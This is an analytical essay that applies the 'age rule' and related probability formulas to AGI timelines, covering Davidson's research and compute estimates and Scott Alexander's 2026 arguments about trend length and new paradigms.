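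With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raised his 2021 estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent, with a range of 2 to 15 per cent. If a typical field grows by 8.6 per cent a year instead, the estimate is only 5.1 per cent. The growth rate of AI research is also uncertain, and figures in his sources range from 3 to 21 per cent a year. If AI research grows by 11 per cent a year, the same calculation now gives a 5 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036, about double the figure for calendar years.

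Davidson admits that his count ignores the important fact that people join a field when it is making impressive progress. The rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is therefore evidence that earlier research went well.

He also counts computation, defining a trial as a 20 per cent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. To compare computation with research, he used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better methods had reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he assumed that 1 per cent more research is equivalent to about 5 per cent more computation.

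Computation has grown much faster than research. Davidson estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. In 2020, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation to train its language model GPT-3. Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7 per cent if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and at 13 per cent if it cost $100 billion. The lower spending figure is already out of date, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Faster spending means more trials before 2036, but also more trials that have already failed.

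His central estimate for computation is 15 per cent, with a range of 2 to 22 per cent. It is higher than the two figures above partly because he gave half the weight to versions with a late start. One of these versions assumes that nobody could have built AGI before developers used about 10^21 operations on a single system, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. Its upper end is 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. It gives each of the 20 tenfold increases in between a 4 per cent chance of producing AGI, and leaves a 20 per cent chance that AGI needs more than 10^41 operations.

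With that version, each failure makes the next step more likely to succeed. Each tenfold increase starts with 4 per cent of the probability, so after ten increases without AGI, 60 per cent remains and the next increase has a 4/60 chance, or 6.7 per cent. The age rule has the opposite effect because it sets no upper limit. Whether 70 years of failure should lower or raise the forecast therefore depends partly on whether we know an amount of effort that would almost certainly be enough.

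### How long the present trend will last

In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied the age rule to AI's rapid progress instead of to the wait for AGI. His Astral Codex Ten essay replies to people who dismiss forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, curves that start out exponential and then flatten. Alexander agrees that AI progress must flatten at some point, but he doubts that people can tell when. Official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but the growth continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted that a METR measure of AI capabilities would level off, and the next model released beat their forecast.

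He thinks a forecaster should model the causes of a trend where possible, but he recommends the age rule for anyone who doesn't trust the existing models of AI progress. People usually date the present era, in which companies improve AI mainly by scaling it up, from 2019. That makes it seven years old, so by the rule it should last about seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent, as Alexander says.

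He also says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. If it were the mean, the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.

Alexander chose his examples because the trends outlasted the forecasts, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Other trends have stopped, such as the decline in the price of nails in the United States, which fell by about 90 per cent between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Someone who had applied the rule in 1940 would have given even odds that the decline would last another 150 years or so.

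The starting date is as debatable here as it is for AI research, and Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. He says the trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and Alexander dates step-by-step reasoning to 2024 in his list of landmarks. Counted from then, the trend is two years old and has an even chance of changing again within the next two years. But that change could be a further acceleration, so an early end to the present trend wouldn't necessarily delay AGI.

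### Two counts that pull apart

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both appeal to the age rule, because its result depends on the starting date. Counting from 1956 gives a 7/77 chance, or 9 per cent, of AGI by the end of 2033, while counting from 2019 gives even odds that rapid progress will last until then.

The two results are logically consistent, because AI could improve rapidly for seven more years and still fall short of AGI. But anyone who accepts both has to think that AI would very likely fall short even if the trend lasted. In that case, the chance of AGI by 2033 would be at most 9/50, or 18 per cent. Someone who believes that seven more years like the last seven would probably produce AGI has to reject one of the counts.

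The rule doesn't determine which count to use. The count from 1956 gives an estimate for AGI directly, but the trend count also requires a judgement about how much more progress AGI needs, which has to be based on what AI systems can and can't do today.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten rejected the whole method. One said a statistical argument from a single data point was barely better than making things up. Another found it strange that the rule's predicted wait gets longer as time passes, but after a reply conceded that this is right for someone with no other information.

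This reader still argued that AI forecasters know more than the time since the last breakthrough. They also know when earlier breakthroughs came, so they can use the gaps between them.

### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

This objection matters most for Alexander's second argument, also from May 2026. Many sceptics say that large language models can't become AGI and that AGI will require a new paradigm. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that a new paradigm may not be far away. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives nine more years until an equally large advance. Deep learning in its modern form is 16 years old, so an advance of that size should take another 16.

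The rule gives a 25 per cent chance that an event will happen within the next third of the present age. That period is three years for an advance as large as the transformer and a little over five for one as large as deep learning. Alexander's figures of three and five years are therefore right, and they support his main point that needing a new paradigm is no reason to rule out AGI in the early 2030s.

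The calculation uses only the latest advance, but his list also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, in 1967. The advances on the list that were at least as large as the transformer date from 1967, 2010 and 2017. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for repeated events can use all three dates. The first only marks the start of the record, so there have been two advances in 59 years, and the chance of no further advance in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/59)². Adding a virtual success raises the power from 2 to 3.

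| Method | Chance of a new paradigm within three years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Age rule, from 2017 only | 25% | 9 years |
| Repeated events, with a virtual success | 14% | 15 years |
| Repeated events, without one | 9% | 24 years |

Sevilla and Erdil recommend including the virtual success for consistency, but they omit it from their worked examples with several earthquakes. With or without it, the wait is well over nine years, because the formula includes the 43 years between 1967 and 2010 without such an advance.

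Alexander would say that those years are a poor guide, because the field was much smaller. New ideas get harder to find, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out, so advances come at roughly constant intervals. Davidson assumes something similar. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are beginning to contribute, so Alexander expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts and calls the rule's prediction an upper bound. If we start the record in 2010 instead of 1967, the formula gives a median of 6.6 years with the virtual success and 16 without it, so nine years is quite possible but not an upper bound.

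We can also check whether more research has brought more paradigms. If AI research has grown by 11 per cent a year, about 61 per cent of it has taken place since 2017. If each researcher-year were equally likely to produce a new paradigm, there would be only a 15 per cent chance that both advances since 1967 came in the first 39 per cent of the work. This is mild evidence that ideas have become harder to find, but it would disappear if step-by-step reasoning turned out to be as important as the transformer.

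AGI may also arrive some time after the paradigm it needs. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years after the transformer was introduced. Alexander thinks the delay would be much shorter now, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and already have the computers for the next paradigm. But one new paradigm may not be enough, just as deep learning and the transformer have not been enough so far. If AGI needs two more advances of that size, the record since 1967 gives a median wait for the second of 37 years (2063) with the virtual success and 59 years (2085) without it.
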